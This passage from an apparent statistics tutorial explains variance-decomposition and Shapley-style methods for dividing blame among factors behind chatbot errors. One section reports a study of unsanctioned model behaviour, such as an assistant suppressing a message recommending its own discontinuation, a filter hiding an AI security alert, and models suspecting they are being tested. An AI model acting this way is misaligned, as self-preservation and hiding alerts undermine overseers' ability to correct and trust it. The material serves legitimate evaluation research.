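Feldman also proves that LMG and PMVD are the only methods that average contributions over orders and meet three conditions. The first is that adding a factor that has no overlap with the others doesn't change the probabilities of the orders among those others, which is why the 0.9 is the same whether or not phrasing is in the regression. The other two are technical. Only PMVD satisfies exclusion, so someone who accepts averaging over orders and these conditions only has to decide whether to require exclusion.

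### Multiplying coefficient by correlation: Pratt's measure

A much simpler rule multiplies each factor's standardised coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. Paul Hoffman proposed it in 1960, and the statistician John Pratt justified it axiomatically in 1987. The products always add up to R². In the helpful-depth case, rarity gets 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.264, and depth gets −0.2 × 0.28 = −0.056.

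With two factors, the product is β₁(β₁ + β₂ρ) = β₁² + β₁β₂ρ, which is the LMG formula without the transfer. Pratt's measure therefore gives each factor half of the cross term. Depth's half is −0.096, which is larger in magnitude than its squared coefficient of 0.04, so its share is negative.

Grömping and several earlier writers reject Pratt's measure because it can give negative shares of variance, which have no clear meaning. Its supporters reply that Pratt's axioms are reasonable and that no other measure satisfies them all. One axiom covers sums of equally correlated causes with equal effects. Suppose five such causes have pairwise correlations of 0.5, and a team adds three of them into one score and the other two into another. The axiom requires the scores' shares to be in the ratio 3 to 2. Pratt's measure gives exactly 60% and 40%, LMG gives 55% and 45%, and PMVD gives 67% and 33%.

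Under another axiom, rewriting a group of factors without changing the information in them should not change the group's importance relative to the other factors. For example, a team might replace reasoning tokens and answer tokens with their sum and difference. Grömping finds this axiom plausible at first glance but objects that the new variables correlate differently with the other factors. Grömping also finds the 3-to-2 axiom convincing only for uncorrelated scores. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, who support the measure, replied in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (2018).

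Grömping reports that the measure's current advocates also treat a negative product as abnormal and want to find its cause before ranking anything, so the two sides are closer in practice than in theory. A negative product means that a factor's coefficient and correlation have opposite signs, as depth's do here. LMG and PMVD give depth a positive share, which hides the opposite signs. A team that reports other shares can therefore still use the measure as a check.

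### Untangling the factors first: CAR scores and relative weights

Other methods replace the correlated factors with uncorrelated stand-ins, for which the division of R² is straightforward. There are infinitely many sets of uncorrelated stand-ins. In 1966, Richard Johnson found the set that stays closest to the original factors, as measured by squared distance. In matrix form it is Z = XP^(−1/2), where X holds the standardised factors and P is their correlation matrix. At a correlation of 0.8, this gives

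stand-in for rarity = 1.491 × rarity − 0.745 × depth

stand-in for depth = 1.491 × depth − 0.745 × rarity

Each stand-in has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their correlations with falsity are 0.447 and 0.089. Their squares, 0.200 and 0.008, add up to 0.208. Statisticians call these correlations CAR scores, short for "correlation-adjusted marginal correlation", and use the squares as shares of the explained variance.

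The weakness of CAR scores is that a stand-in can differ considerably from its factor. Depth's stand-in correlates with depth at 0.894 but also with rarity at 0.447. It has a small positive correlation with falsity, although depth itself reduces falsity in this example.

Relative weights, which Jeff Johnson proposed in 2000, add a step that passes the stand-ins' shares back to the original factors. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, describe the procedure as transforming the factors, crediting the stand-ins, and reallocating the credit by squared correlations. Here the squared correlations are 0.894² = 0.8 and 0.447² = 0.2, so rarity gets 80% of its own stand-in's credit and 20% of the credit of depth's stand-in:

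rarity: 0.8 × 0.200 + 0.2 × 0.008 = 0.1616

depth: 0.2 × 0.200 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0464

These are exactly the LMG shares. The two methods always agree for two factors, and they still agree if a third, uncorrelated factor such as phrasing is added. With three or more mutually correlated factors they usually differ, though often only slightly.

In 2014, Thomas, Zumbo and colleagues proved the two-factor result but still recommended that researchers stop using relative weights. They argued that the last step, which regresses the original factors on the stand-ins, rests on flawed theory. Grömping prefers LMG where it is feasible but thinks their rejection of relative weights is too sweeping.

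Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, judged such methods by how closely they approximate LMG rather than by their original theory. They simulated a wide range of correlation patterns among 3 to 10 factors and measured agreement with the LMG ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau for relative weights was 0.94 with 3 factors and 0.88 with 10.

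The approximation gets worse if most of the factors are correlated with each other. The stand-ins have to be uncorrelated, so none of them can stay close to its own factor, and the last step spreads each one's credit almost evenly across the factors. Chang and Chen call this the levelling problem. In one data set, seven aspects of job performance were used to predict supervisors' overall ratings. Switching from LMG to relative weights lowered the strongest aspect's share from 21.3% to 19.1% and moved communication skills from fifth place to third.

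An older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo reallocates the credit by squared regression coefficients instead of squared correlations. It did better on the job data but has another fault. It tends to favour factors with much higher variance inflation factors than the rest, whatever the outcome is. *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2026) analyses this bias and adjusts the reallocation so that no factor starts with an advantage. In the paper's simulations, the corrected method often approximates LMG better than relative weights do when the factors mostly move together.

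Chang and Chen suggest two checks for deciding whether to use relative weights. The first divides the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how far the factors move together, by the square root of the number of factors. Relative weights are a good choice if the result is below 1.5. The second divides the largest variance inflation factor by the number of factors, and multicollinearity counts as mild if the result is below 4. In the helpful-depth case, the results are 1.8/√3 = 1.04 and 2.78/3 = 0.93, both well below the limits.

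This is a good defence of relative weights as a shortcut, but it takes LMG as the standard and so won't persuade anyone who rejects LMG. The simulations also stop at 10 factors, where a computer can still calculate LMG directly. The shortcut matters most with dozens of factors, where there is less evidence that it works.

### Which methods meet which criteria

Grömping compares methods by four criteria. The shares should add up to R², none should be negative, and the method should satisfy exclusion and inclusion. Inclusion requires a nonzero share for any factor whose coefficient is not zero. The table shows how the methods fare on these criteria and gives their results for the helpful-depth case. Phrasing gets 0.09 in every row.

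| Method | Rarity | Depth | Adds up to R² | Never negative | Exclusion | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 0.1936 | 0.0784 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Last-in | 0.1296 | 0.0144 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed order, rarity first | 0.1936 | 0.0144 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LMG | 0.1616 | 0.0464 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| PMVD | 0.1872 | 0.0208 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pratt's measure | 0.264 | −0.056 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
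| Squared CAR scores | 0.200 | 0.008 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Relative weights | 0.1616 | 0.0464 | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly always |

Inclusion fails only when effects cancel exactly. If depth's coefficient were −0.48, its correlation with falsity would be zero, so its first-in contribution and Pratt's measure would be zero too. CAR scores can also fail this way, although Grömping lists Pratt's measure as the only decomposition that can. With a coefficient of −0.3, depth's CAR score would be zero. Relative weights can fail with three or more factors, but only in contrived cases.

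PMVD is the only method in the table that meets all four criteria. Whether that makes it the best method depends on whether exclusion is desirable.

### The dispute over exclusion

Feldman objects that LMG can make a factor look important just because it correlates with factors that matter. In the no-effect case, for example, LMG gives depth 0.08, almost as much as it gives phrasing. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats the same behaviour in a related Shapley method as a fundamental problem and leaves that method out of its numerical comparisons. The paper also objects that a factor's share depends on the coefficients of the factors correlated with it.

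Grömping, by contrast, accepts exclusion for prediction but not for causal questions. In *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices* (2025), Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon describe the choice as a conflict between exclusion and "grouping", the requirement that highly correlated factors get similar shares. A method can't fully satisfy both when one of two highly correlated factors has a zero coefficient. Clouvel et al. recommend exclusion for questions about direct influence, and grouping if the correlations carry useful information.

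This seems correct, and it means neither side is right in every case. But two practical problems weaken the case for PMVD even when exclusion is desirable.

Measurement error can give depth a nonzero coefficient even when depth has no effect. For example, if rarity is measured with a reliability of 0.7, PMVD assigns depth about 39% of the variance that the two factors explain together.

In simulations with four factors and 100 or 1,000 observations, Grömping found that PMVD shares usually varied more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the factors were positively correlated. PMVD shares varied less for factors whose true coefficient was zero. Overall, Grömping judged LMG preferable for stability.

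The helpful-depth case shows why. When the estimate for depth comes out too low, the estimate for rarity tends to come out too high, because the two factors are correlated. The following table shows what happens with 100 answers if depth's estimate is off by one standard error, about 0.14, and rarity's shifts by the amount to be expected:

| Estimated coefficients | Depth's portion under LMG | Depth's portion under PMVD |
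|---|---|---|
| Rarity 0.71, depth −0.34 | 20% | 19% |
| Rarity 0.60, depth −0.20 (true values) | 22% | 10% |
| Rarity 0.49, depth −0.06 | 28% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the variance that rarity and depth explain together. PMVD's weights depend on squared coefficients, so an ordinary estimation error can make depth look either negligible or about as important as it does under LMG. A larger sample reduces the problem.

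Teams should therefore report the uncertainty of their shares. They usually estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from their data with replacement and recalculating the shares each time. The resulting intervals can be too narrow. In some of Grömping's simulations, bootstrap intervals for LMG missed the true share up to about twice as often as they should have.

### What dominance analysis adds

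An average over orders can hide the fact that one factor adds more R² than another in some orders and less in others. Dominance analysis, which the psychologist David Budescu introduced in 1993, gives each factor its LMG share and also compares the factors pair by pair. Factor A *generally dominates* factor B if its LMG share is larger. It *completely dominates* B if it adds more R² than B does to every subset of the remaining factors.

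In the helpful-depth case, phrasing completely dominates depth. Phrasing explains 0.09 of the variance and depth 0.0784 when each is added to an empty regression. When each is added to a regression that already contains rarity, they explain a further 0.09 and 0.0144. Rarity completely dominates the other two, so the ranking of rarity, phrasing, depth holds in every comparison.

In the no-effect case, however, neither depth nor phrasing completely dominates the other. Depth explains more of the variance alone (0.16 against 0.09) but adds nothing once rarity is in the regression. Phrasing has the larger LMG share by only 0.01, and that lead depends on averaging two opposite results, so a team should hesitate to report the ranking.

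Dominance analysis also gives each factor a "joint contribution", which is its first-in contribution minus its LMG share. In the helpful-depth case this is 0.032 for both rarity and depth, or half of the common part of 0.064. Grömping recommends reporting joint contributions alongside LMG but advises against the most detailed forms of dominance and commonality analysis. With ten factors, commonality analysis produces 1,023 parts, and Grömping thinks a team would do better to spend the effort on a more detailed causal model.

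### How the cost grows

LMG requires the R² of every subset of the factors. With p factors there are 2^p − 1 subsets, not counting the empty one, so each additional factor roughly doubles the work:

| Factors | Regressions for LMG | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 34 | about 17 billion | 3 × 10³⁸ |

LMG doesn't have to go through the orders one by one, because it treats all orders with the same factors before j alike. PMVD gives those orders different weights, but Feldman provides a recursion that also needs only the subsets. Let w(S) be the R² that the full regression loses when the team removes the set of factors S. Then

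P(S) = w(S) / [the sum, over each factor j in S, of 1/P(S without j)]

PMVD share of j = P(all factors) / P(all factors except j)

The recursion starts from single factors, for which P equals w, so P is 0.1296 for rarity and 0.0144 for depth. For the pair, P is 0.208/(1/0.1296 + 1/0.0144) = 0.002696. Dividing this by depth's value of 0.0144 gives rarity's share of 0.1872 again.

Neither LMG nor PMVD is practical to compute exactly with dozens of factors. Coleman notes that LMG can be approximated by sampling, but doubts that a similar approximation would work for PMVD. Relative weights need only one matrix calculation. Clouvel and colleagues used them on 34 numerical features of house sales in Ames, Iowa, and then calculated all the measures for the ten most influential features. This is sensible, but the ten features' shares come from a smaller regression, in which a feature can be given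 credit that would otherwise have gone to a correlated feature the team dropped.

A team can also treat several related factors as one, for example by entering five measures of prompt wording together as a single "phrasing" factor. This takes less computation and is often easier to interpret, because the team is more likely to want to know the importance of wording than of each measure.

### Choosing a method

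If the team wants to know which measurements it can stop collecting, it should look at last-in contributions or PMVD. In an example from Clouvel and colleagues, the inputs are errors in the 13 layers of an optical filter, and these errors correlate at 0.95. A Shapley method gave every layer more than 5% of the variance, so a 5% cut-off removed none of them. A proportional method similar to PMVD put seven layers below 5%, and a model without those seven still predicted 98.8% of the variance, compared with 99.5% for the model with all 13.

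However, LMG and its approximations can also be useful for prediction. Chang and Chen ranked predictors by such measures and built models from the highest-ranked ones. These models often predicted better than the lasso, a standard selection method, particularly when the data contained clusters of highly correlated predictors. Their comparison did not include PMVD.

If the team wants a first indication of what might be causing false answers and can't say how the factors influence each other, LMG is the better choice. Relative weights can replace it if there are too many factors, as long as the factors don't all move together. If the team knows the causal order, it should estimate direct and total effects instead of averaging over orders it knows are wrong.

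Software may also limit the choice of method. In 2022 Coleman reported that PMVD was patented in the United States, and Grömping's R package relaimpo offered it only to users outside the country. Another R function, *pmvd*, calculates it for linear and logistic regressions.

Grömping suggests calculating both LMG and PMVD and comparing them. Here, both rank rarity first, phrasing second and depth third. LMG gives rarity 54% of R² and depth 16%, while PMVD gives them 63% and 7%. The team can be fairly confident in the ranking as a description of its logs, but whenever it reports depth's share, it should also report that depth's coefficient is negative. Otherwise someone may read "depth, 16% of the blame" as a reason to cut the reasoning budget, which in this example would make the answers worse.

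## Yes-or-no harms and non-linear effects

Some harms either happen or don't, such as a model leaking a confidential document. R² is a poor measure of how well a factor explains such an event, especially a rare one. Suppose half of all prompts carry a 0.1% risk of a leak and the other half carry a 1% risk. The factor that separates the two halves multiplies the risk by ten but explains only about 0.4% of the variance, because almost all the variance comes from chance within each half.

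The methods for splitting R² also assume that each factor's effect does not depend on the values of the other factors. The remedy for both problems is to keep averaging over orders but replace R² with another value function.

### Logistic regression and log-likelihood

Logistic regression predicts the odds of harm, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the factors, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Take another invented example, with 400 prompts:

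| | Neutral prompt | Misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact | 10 of 100 harmful | 50 of 100 harmful |
| Rare fact | 50 of 100 harmful | 90 of 100 harmful |

The odds are 1/9 in the first cell, 1 in the next two and 9 in the last. A rare fact and a misleading prompt therefore each multiply the odds by 9.

The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all answers, of the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigned to what actually happened. It is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

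| Factors in the regression | Log-likelihood | Gain over no factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | −277.3 | 0 |
| Rarity | −244.3 | 32.9 |
| Phrasing | −244.3 | 32.9 |
| Both | −203.6 | 73.6 |

Rarity and phrasing are uncorrelated here, but their joint gain in log-likelihood is more than 65.8, the sum of their separate gains. R² in a linear regression would simply add, and in these data each factor explains 16% of the variance and the two together explain exactly 32%. The log-likelihood gains don't add because a logistic regression on rarity alone lumps neutral and misleading prompts together, which pulls its predictions towards the middle. That regression also estimates that a rare fact multiplies the odds by only 5.4. A logistic coefficient thus depends on which other factors are in the regression, even uncorrelated ones, so teams with different lists of factors shouldn't compare their coefficients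 directly.

### Hierarchical partitioning

In 1991 Chevan and Sutherland extended the idea behind LMG to regressions of this kind and called the method hierarchical partitioning. It averages each factor's gain in fit over all orders of entry, as LMG averages gains in R². In the example, rarity adds 32.9 if it enters first and 73.6 − 32.9 = 40.7 if it enters last, so its share is the average, 36.8, and phrasing gets the same share.

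Ecologists often use the method to explain why a species is present in some places and absent in others. *Contrasting habitat associations of imperilled endemic stream fishes* applies it with logistic regression and log-likelihood, and reports each habitat variable's independent contribution (the average gain) and joint contribution. The paper attributes the joint contribution to correlation with other variables. This is usually reasonable, but in the 400-prompt example both factors have a joint contribution of 32.9 − 36.8 = −3.9 even though they are uncorrelated.

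The same paper counts a variable as important if its share exceeds 100% divided by the number of variables, which was 14.3% here. A team should avoid this rule, because adding a few useless factors to the list lowers the threshold for all the others.

The choice of average also matters. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study with 15 correlated predictors, fitted all 32,767 possible regressions and scored them on held-out data, which protects well against overfitting. It then took a plain average of each predictor's gains over all pairs of regressions that differ only in whether they include it. Hierarchical partitioning instead averages the gains within each subset size, then across sizes. With 15 predictors, it gives what a predictor explains alone a weight of 1/15, compared with 1/16,384 in a plain average. Plain averages also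 need not add up to the total.

Software can also introduce errors. The standard R package for hierarchical partitioning came with a warning about a "minor rounding error" for more than nine variables. Olea, Mateo-Tomás and de Frutos (2010), in *Estimating and Modelling Bias of the Hierarchical Partitioning Public-Domain Software*, found in simulations that the order in which the user listed the variables considerably affected the results. The method is meant to remove the influence of order, so when the list of factors is long, it is worth shuffling the columns and checking that the shares stay the same.

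### A large experiment on unsanctioned behaviour

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides responsibility in this way for a more serious kind of failure. It studies *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that people would disapprove of. In one of its 11 test environments, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about an AI.

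Their main question was how much of this behaviour is strategic. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different goals will pursue similar means, such as keeping themselves running. If it describes language models, then threats, conflicting goals and human oversight should change what models do. Järviniemi and colleagues varied six factors of this strategic kind and six others for comparison:

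| Strategic factor | Values | Non-strategic factor | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated in the instructions | 2 | Instruction against misaligned actions | 5 |
| Conflict between the AI's goal and people's | 2 | Instruction about acting independently | 5 |
| Threat to the AI | 3 | Instruction about how to reason | 6 |
| Human review of its actions | 2 | Amount of irrelevant material | 2 |
| Whether the action would work | 2 | Calendar date | 8 |
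| Claimed privacy of its reasoning | 8 | Label for the reasoning section | 8 |

They drew the value of each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Another model judged each sample against a written description of the behaviour in question and found it in 21% of them. For each of the 23 models, they then fitted four logistic regressions, with a separate intercept for each environment, and recorded the log-likelihoods:

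- A, with only the strategic factors
- B, with only the non-strategic factors
- C, with all 12 factors
- D, with no factors

Subtracting D from the other three gives the gains A′, B′ and C′. The strategic share is

(A′ − B′ + C′) / (2C′)

This is a Shapley value with two players, the strategic and the non-strategic factors. The strategic factors add A′ if they enter first and C′ − B′ if they enter last. Dividing the average, (A′ + C′ − B′)/2, by the total gain C′ gives the formula. For example, with A′ = 30, B′ = 40 and C′ = 50, the strategic factors add 30 if they enter first and 10 if last, an average of 20, so their share is 20/50 = 0.4. The non-strategic factors add 40 if they enter first and 20 if last, an average of 30, so their share is 0.6.

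Across the 17 models with conclusive data, the strategic share averaged slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. Data on the other six models were inconclusive. The largest individual effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned actions and instructions about independence. When stated goals and goal conflicts had a significant effect in an environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that models weren't reasoning closely about consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that this factor was often subtle, while conflicts and threats took up several paragraphs.

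### What the even split depends on

The independent design removes most of the dispute over which rule to use. In the worked example, the strategic share could be anything from 20% to 60% depending on the order of entry, because the two groups overlap by 20 points out of 50. Independently set factors should overlap very little. If the strategic group added 30 points alone, the other group 40, and both together 70, the strategic share would be 43% (30/70) in either order. Logistic regression leaves a small discrepancy, as the 400-prompt example showed, but it matters far less than the overlap between correlated factors.

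Under this design, the results still depend on how often each value occurs. Järviniemi and colleagues included a stated goal in 89% of runs because they expected more unsanctioned behaviour with one. For a small effect, the gain in log-likelihood is roughly proportional to the factor's variance, so an 89–11 split yields only about 39% of the gain from an even split. Each of the three instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions appeared in 5% of runs, which similarly reduced the non-strategic share. The researchers point out that no distribution is the natural one, since even equal frequencies depend on which options are listed.

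Factors with many values can also look more important than they are. To compare models of different ability, Järviniemi and colleagues added up the absolute values of each factor's coefficients. A date factor with eight dates, each with an effect of 0.1 in either direction, scores 0.8, while a two-valued factor with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 scores 0.6. They therefore advise against using this score to compare one factor with another.

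The strategic share has a milder version of the same problem, because a regression with more coefficients has more chances to fit noise. A factor with k values has k − 1 free coefficients, so the strategic factors, with 19 values in total, have 13 coefficients, and the non-strategic factors, with 34 values, have 28. In ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, each useless free coefficient raises the log-likelihood by about half a point on average. If the gains of 30, 40 and 50 came from such a fit, subtracting half a point per coefficient would reduce them to 23.5, 26 and 29.5, and the strategic share would rise from 40% to 46%. Järviniemi and colleagues say they noticed too late that they should have made a correction of this kind, and they expect that it would have raised their strategic shares only slightly.

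*The relationship between newspaper reading preferences and attitudes towards autism* divides adjusted R² among the predictors, which can give a useless predictor a negative share. It then counts negative shares as zero, so the remaining shares can add up to more than the total.

The researchers say it is unclear whether half is high or low. The figure is also half of what the regression explains, not half of the behaviour. For a few combinations of model and environment, they ran the same configurations 30 times to find out how much of the variation anyone could predict from the configuration. Even with extra factors specific to the environment, the logistic regression captured only about half of this predictable variation on average, and the 12 main factors alone often captured much less.

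The figure also depends on debatable cases. In one environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification when the company's goals conflicted with their own instructions, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned because the email didn't go out. When Järviniemi and colleagues dropped this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the strategic share fell substantially for the more capable half of the models. The experiment is strong evidence that strategic features of a situation affect what models do, but weak evidence about their motives. Some models also said they suspected a test, so they might behave differently in real use.

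### Circular analysis

At first, the environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until it appeared. This risks circular analysis, in which the search for a failure also produces the evidence about its cause.

Suppose an engineer threatens a model with replacement and sees no failures. The engineer rewrites the scenario, keeping the threat, until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Almost any change to the scenario would probably have reduced the failure rate, because the engineer chose the wording that produced misbehaviour with the threat in place. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model was protecting itself.

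Part of this is luck. If an engineer tries 20 wordings, runs each one 20 times, and every wording has a true failure rate of 5%, there is about a 79% chance that at least one wording fails three or more times, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. New runs of the chosen wording would correct for this luck, but not for having fitted the wording to one scenario.

To protect against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors, and kept the modifications that raised the average rate. This only partly works, because common combinations had more influence on which modifications were kept, so the estimates for rare combinations may be too low. It also doesn't make the scenarios realistic. Any team faces the same problem, and can use the same protection, if it searches for prompts that break its chatbot and then removes one feature at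 a time to find the cause.

### Sobol' indices and correlated factors

The logistic regression in this experiment still assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale. Engineers who study computer simulations often can't assume that effects add up on any scale, and their standard tool is the Sobol' index. To calculate one, group the cases that have the same values for a set S of factors, average the outcome in each group, and measure how much these averages vary:

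v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X_S] is the average outcome for given values of the factors in S. Unlike the R² of a linear regression, v(S) captures curved effects and interactions. The Sobol' index of a single factor is v for that factor alone. The index of a pair is what the two factors explain together minus what each explains alone, and it measures their interaction. In the earlier example where an answer was false only if a rare fact and a misleading prompt occurred together, the three shares of one third were Sobol' indices.

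If the factors are independent, these indices are never negative and add up to everything the factors explain. If the factors are correlated, the pair index no longer measures interaction. In the helpful-depth case, v equals R² if the factors are normally distributed, so the index for rarity and depth is the negative of the common part from commonality analysis, or −0.064. The equation for this case contains no interaction, so the whole amount comes from correlation. If the coefficient for depth were −0.4, the index would be +0.051 and would look like a real interaction.

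*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) reviews many attempts to adapt the variance decomposition to correlated factors. One gives each factor four indices, which include or leave out what it shares with the others. Another splits the variance into correlated and uncorrelated parts, some of which can be negative. None gives a unique answer comparable to the one for independent factors.

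### Shapley effects

The statistician Art Owen proposed replacing separate interaction indices with a Shapley method that uses v(S) as its value function. The resulting shares, called Shapley effects, are never negative, and they divide each interaction and overlap among the factors involved. For a linear equation with normally distributed factors, they equal the LMG shares.

An invented example shows what they add. Suppose reasoning helps on obscure facts, does nothing on facts of average rarity, and leads the model astray on familiar ones:

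falsity = rarity − rarity × depth

Both factors have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the team sets depth at random, the variance of falsity is 2, half from rarity and half from the product. Rarity alone explains 1 unit of this variance, and depth alone explains none because its good and bad effects cancel on average. Rarity adds 1 if it enters first and 2 if it enters last, for an average of 1.5, or 75%. Depth adds 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters last, for an average of 0.5, or 25%. A linear regression would miss depth's effect because it would give depth a coefficient of zero.

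The next table adds the case where rarity and depth correlate at 0.8, and a second method, proportional marginal effects.

| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by rarity alone | 1 | 2.28 |
| Variance explained by depth alone | 0 | 1.92 |
| Variance explained by both | 2 | 2.64 |
| Shapley effects: rarity, depth | 75%, 25% | 57%, 43% |
| Proportional marginal effects: rarity, depth | 67%, 33% | 67%, 33% |

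Correlation brings the Shapley effects closer together, as it does with LMG shares.

Together, interactions and correlations can also change the share of a factor that isn't correlated with any other. Iooss and Prieur analyse an equation that, in the terms used here, is falsity = rarity + phrasing × depth. With no correlations and equal variances, phrasing gets 25%. If rarity and depth correlate at 0.8, phrasing gets about 30%, even though it remains independent of both. This is because rarity now helps to predict depth, so phrasing becomes informative once rarity is known, even before depth is known. In the linear examples, phrasing got 0.09 under every rule, but that guarantee doesn't extend to equations like this one.

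### Proportional marginal effects

Like LMG, Shapley effects can give credit to a factor that the equation doesn't use, which some specialists call "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) introduces a non-linear counterpart of PMVD that avoids this. With two factors, it divides the explained variance in proportion to how much is lost when each factor is removed. In the lottery version of the example, removing rarity loses 2 units and removing depth loses 1, so the shares are two thirds and one third. At a correlation of 0.8, the losses are 0.72 and 0.36, so the shares are the same. With more factors, the method applies PMVD's recursion to these losses.

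Herin and colleagues prove that a factor gets a zero share if the others determine the outcome without it, provided that no factor is an exact function of the rest. They also tried the method on a simulated robot arm whose eight inputs were four segment lengths and four strongly correlated joint angles. The longest segment's share was 48%, compared with 35% under Shapley effects. One of the angles got 15% instead of 10% and ranked second instead of third.

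Herin and colleagues see this sharper ranking as an advantage. It helps in deciding which inputs to drop, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because the robot arm has no known true division to compare it with. The dispute over exclusion in the linear case also applies here.

### Thresholds and rare failures

Turning a score into a yes-or-no outcome can create interactions where there were none. Suppose rarity and phrasing each take a value from 1 to 6, like two independent dice, and falsity is their sum. The team calls an answer harmful if the sum reaches some threshold:

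| Threshold | Harmful answers | Rarity's share | Phrasing's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 12 | 3% | 14% | 14% | 71% |

The model works the same way in both rows, but at the higher threshold harm requires both factors to be at their maximum, so neither explains much alone. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, show the same pattern for the sum of three independent normal variables. They propose applying Shapley effects directly to the failure event. In their example of a river behind a dyke, the causes of a high water level may not be the causes of a flood. A team concerned with rare, severe harms should likewise analyse those harms directly, because the division of blame for average falsity may not apply to them.

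Another option is to divide a predictor's ability to tell harmful answers from safe ones among the factors it uses. A common measure of this ability is the AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a random harmful answer a higher risk score than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (Hué, Hurlin and colleagues, 2025) divides the excess over 0.5 with a Shapley method. In its illustration, an AUC of 0.78 is the 0.50 baseline plus 0.14, 0.10 and 0.04 from three factors.

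The method fits the predictor once and averages over the values of any factor left out, instead of fitting a new regression for each subset of factors. A factor that the predictor ignores therefore gets a share of zero. This suits a team auditing an existing risk score, but it explains the score's performance rather than what caused the harm.

### Choosing a value function and a rule

Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects are two of many possible rules. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of rules whose shares always add up to the total. Rules in the *Weber set* average what each factor adds when it enters, using any chosen probabilities for the orders of entry. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value, and a team that knows part of the causal structure can rule out orders that contradict it. Rules in the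 *Harsanyi set* first calculate what each combination of factors adds beyond its smaller combinations, then divide that amount among its members using any chosen weights. In the lottery example, rarity adds 1 alone, depth adds 0 alone, and the pair adds a further 1. The Shapley value splits that further 1 equally, but another rule could give it all to depth because the team can change depth but can't easily change rarity.

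Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the value function matters more than the rule, and the lottery example supports this. If the value function is the R² of a linear regression, depth adds nothing to any subset, so no rule in either family can give it a share. The axioms people cite in favour of the Shapley value don't help here, because they only govern how to combine the subsets' values. But the rule also matters when factors are correlated. In the helpful-depth case, LMG and PMVD use the same value function, but LMG gives depth 16% of R² and PMVD gives it 7%.

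### What estimation costs

Calculating the shares is cheap compared with estimating v(S) for every subset. The direct method fixes the factors in S, draws new values for the others that respect the correlations, collects new answers, and repeats this many times. The 2021 article by Il Idrissi and colleagues puts the number of runs at

N + d! × (d − 1) × N_v × N_p

where d is the number of factors, N is the number of runs for estimating the overall failure rate, N_v is the number of settings to fix, and N_p is the number of runs per setting. With three factors, 1,000 settings and 100 runs each, that is 1.2 million answers plus N. With 12 factors it is over 500 trillion.

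Sampling only some of the orders makes this manageable. Iooss and Prieur use one setting and three runs at each step, as an earlier paper recommends. At that rate, 10,000 random orders of 12 factors would take about 330,000 answers, not counting N. Proportional marginal effects need the same estimates of v(S) as Shapley effects, so a team that has estimated v(S) for every subset can calculate both without collecting more answers.

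A team with only logs can't draw new answers for a chosen rarity and depth, but it can treat answers with similar values as repeats of one another. Herin and colleagues analysed the robot arm this way, using 2,000 simulated cases. A team can also fit a flexible statistical model to a limited number of runs and use that model in place of the original. Iooss and Prieur tested this on a standard function with three inputs. A substitute built from 200 runs predicted 98% of the variance and gave accurate Shapley effects, but the estimates quickly got worse with substitutes built from 100 and 50 runs, which predicted 88% and 78%. Chatbot answers vary randomly, unlike the test function's outputs, so a team would need considerably more than 200 of them, even for three factors.

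## Paradoxes that a blame share can hide

A team can calculate blame shares correctly and still misread them. A share is one positive percentage, so it doesn't show whether the factor has any effect or whether that effect is good or bad. The share can also change because the team measured the same thing twice, or because the factor corrects an error in another measurement. Other numbers in the regression output usually reveal these problems, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

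### Blame without effect

In the no-effect case, depth has a coefficient of zero, but LMG still assigns it 0.08 of the variance, or 23.5% of R². Rarity gets 0.17 and phrasing 0.09. PMVD assigns 0.25 to rarity, 0.09 to phrasing and nothing to depth, the same result as leaving depth out of the regression.

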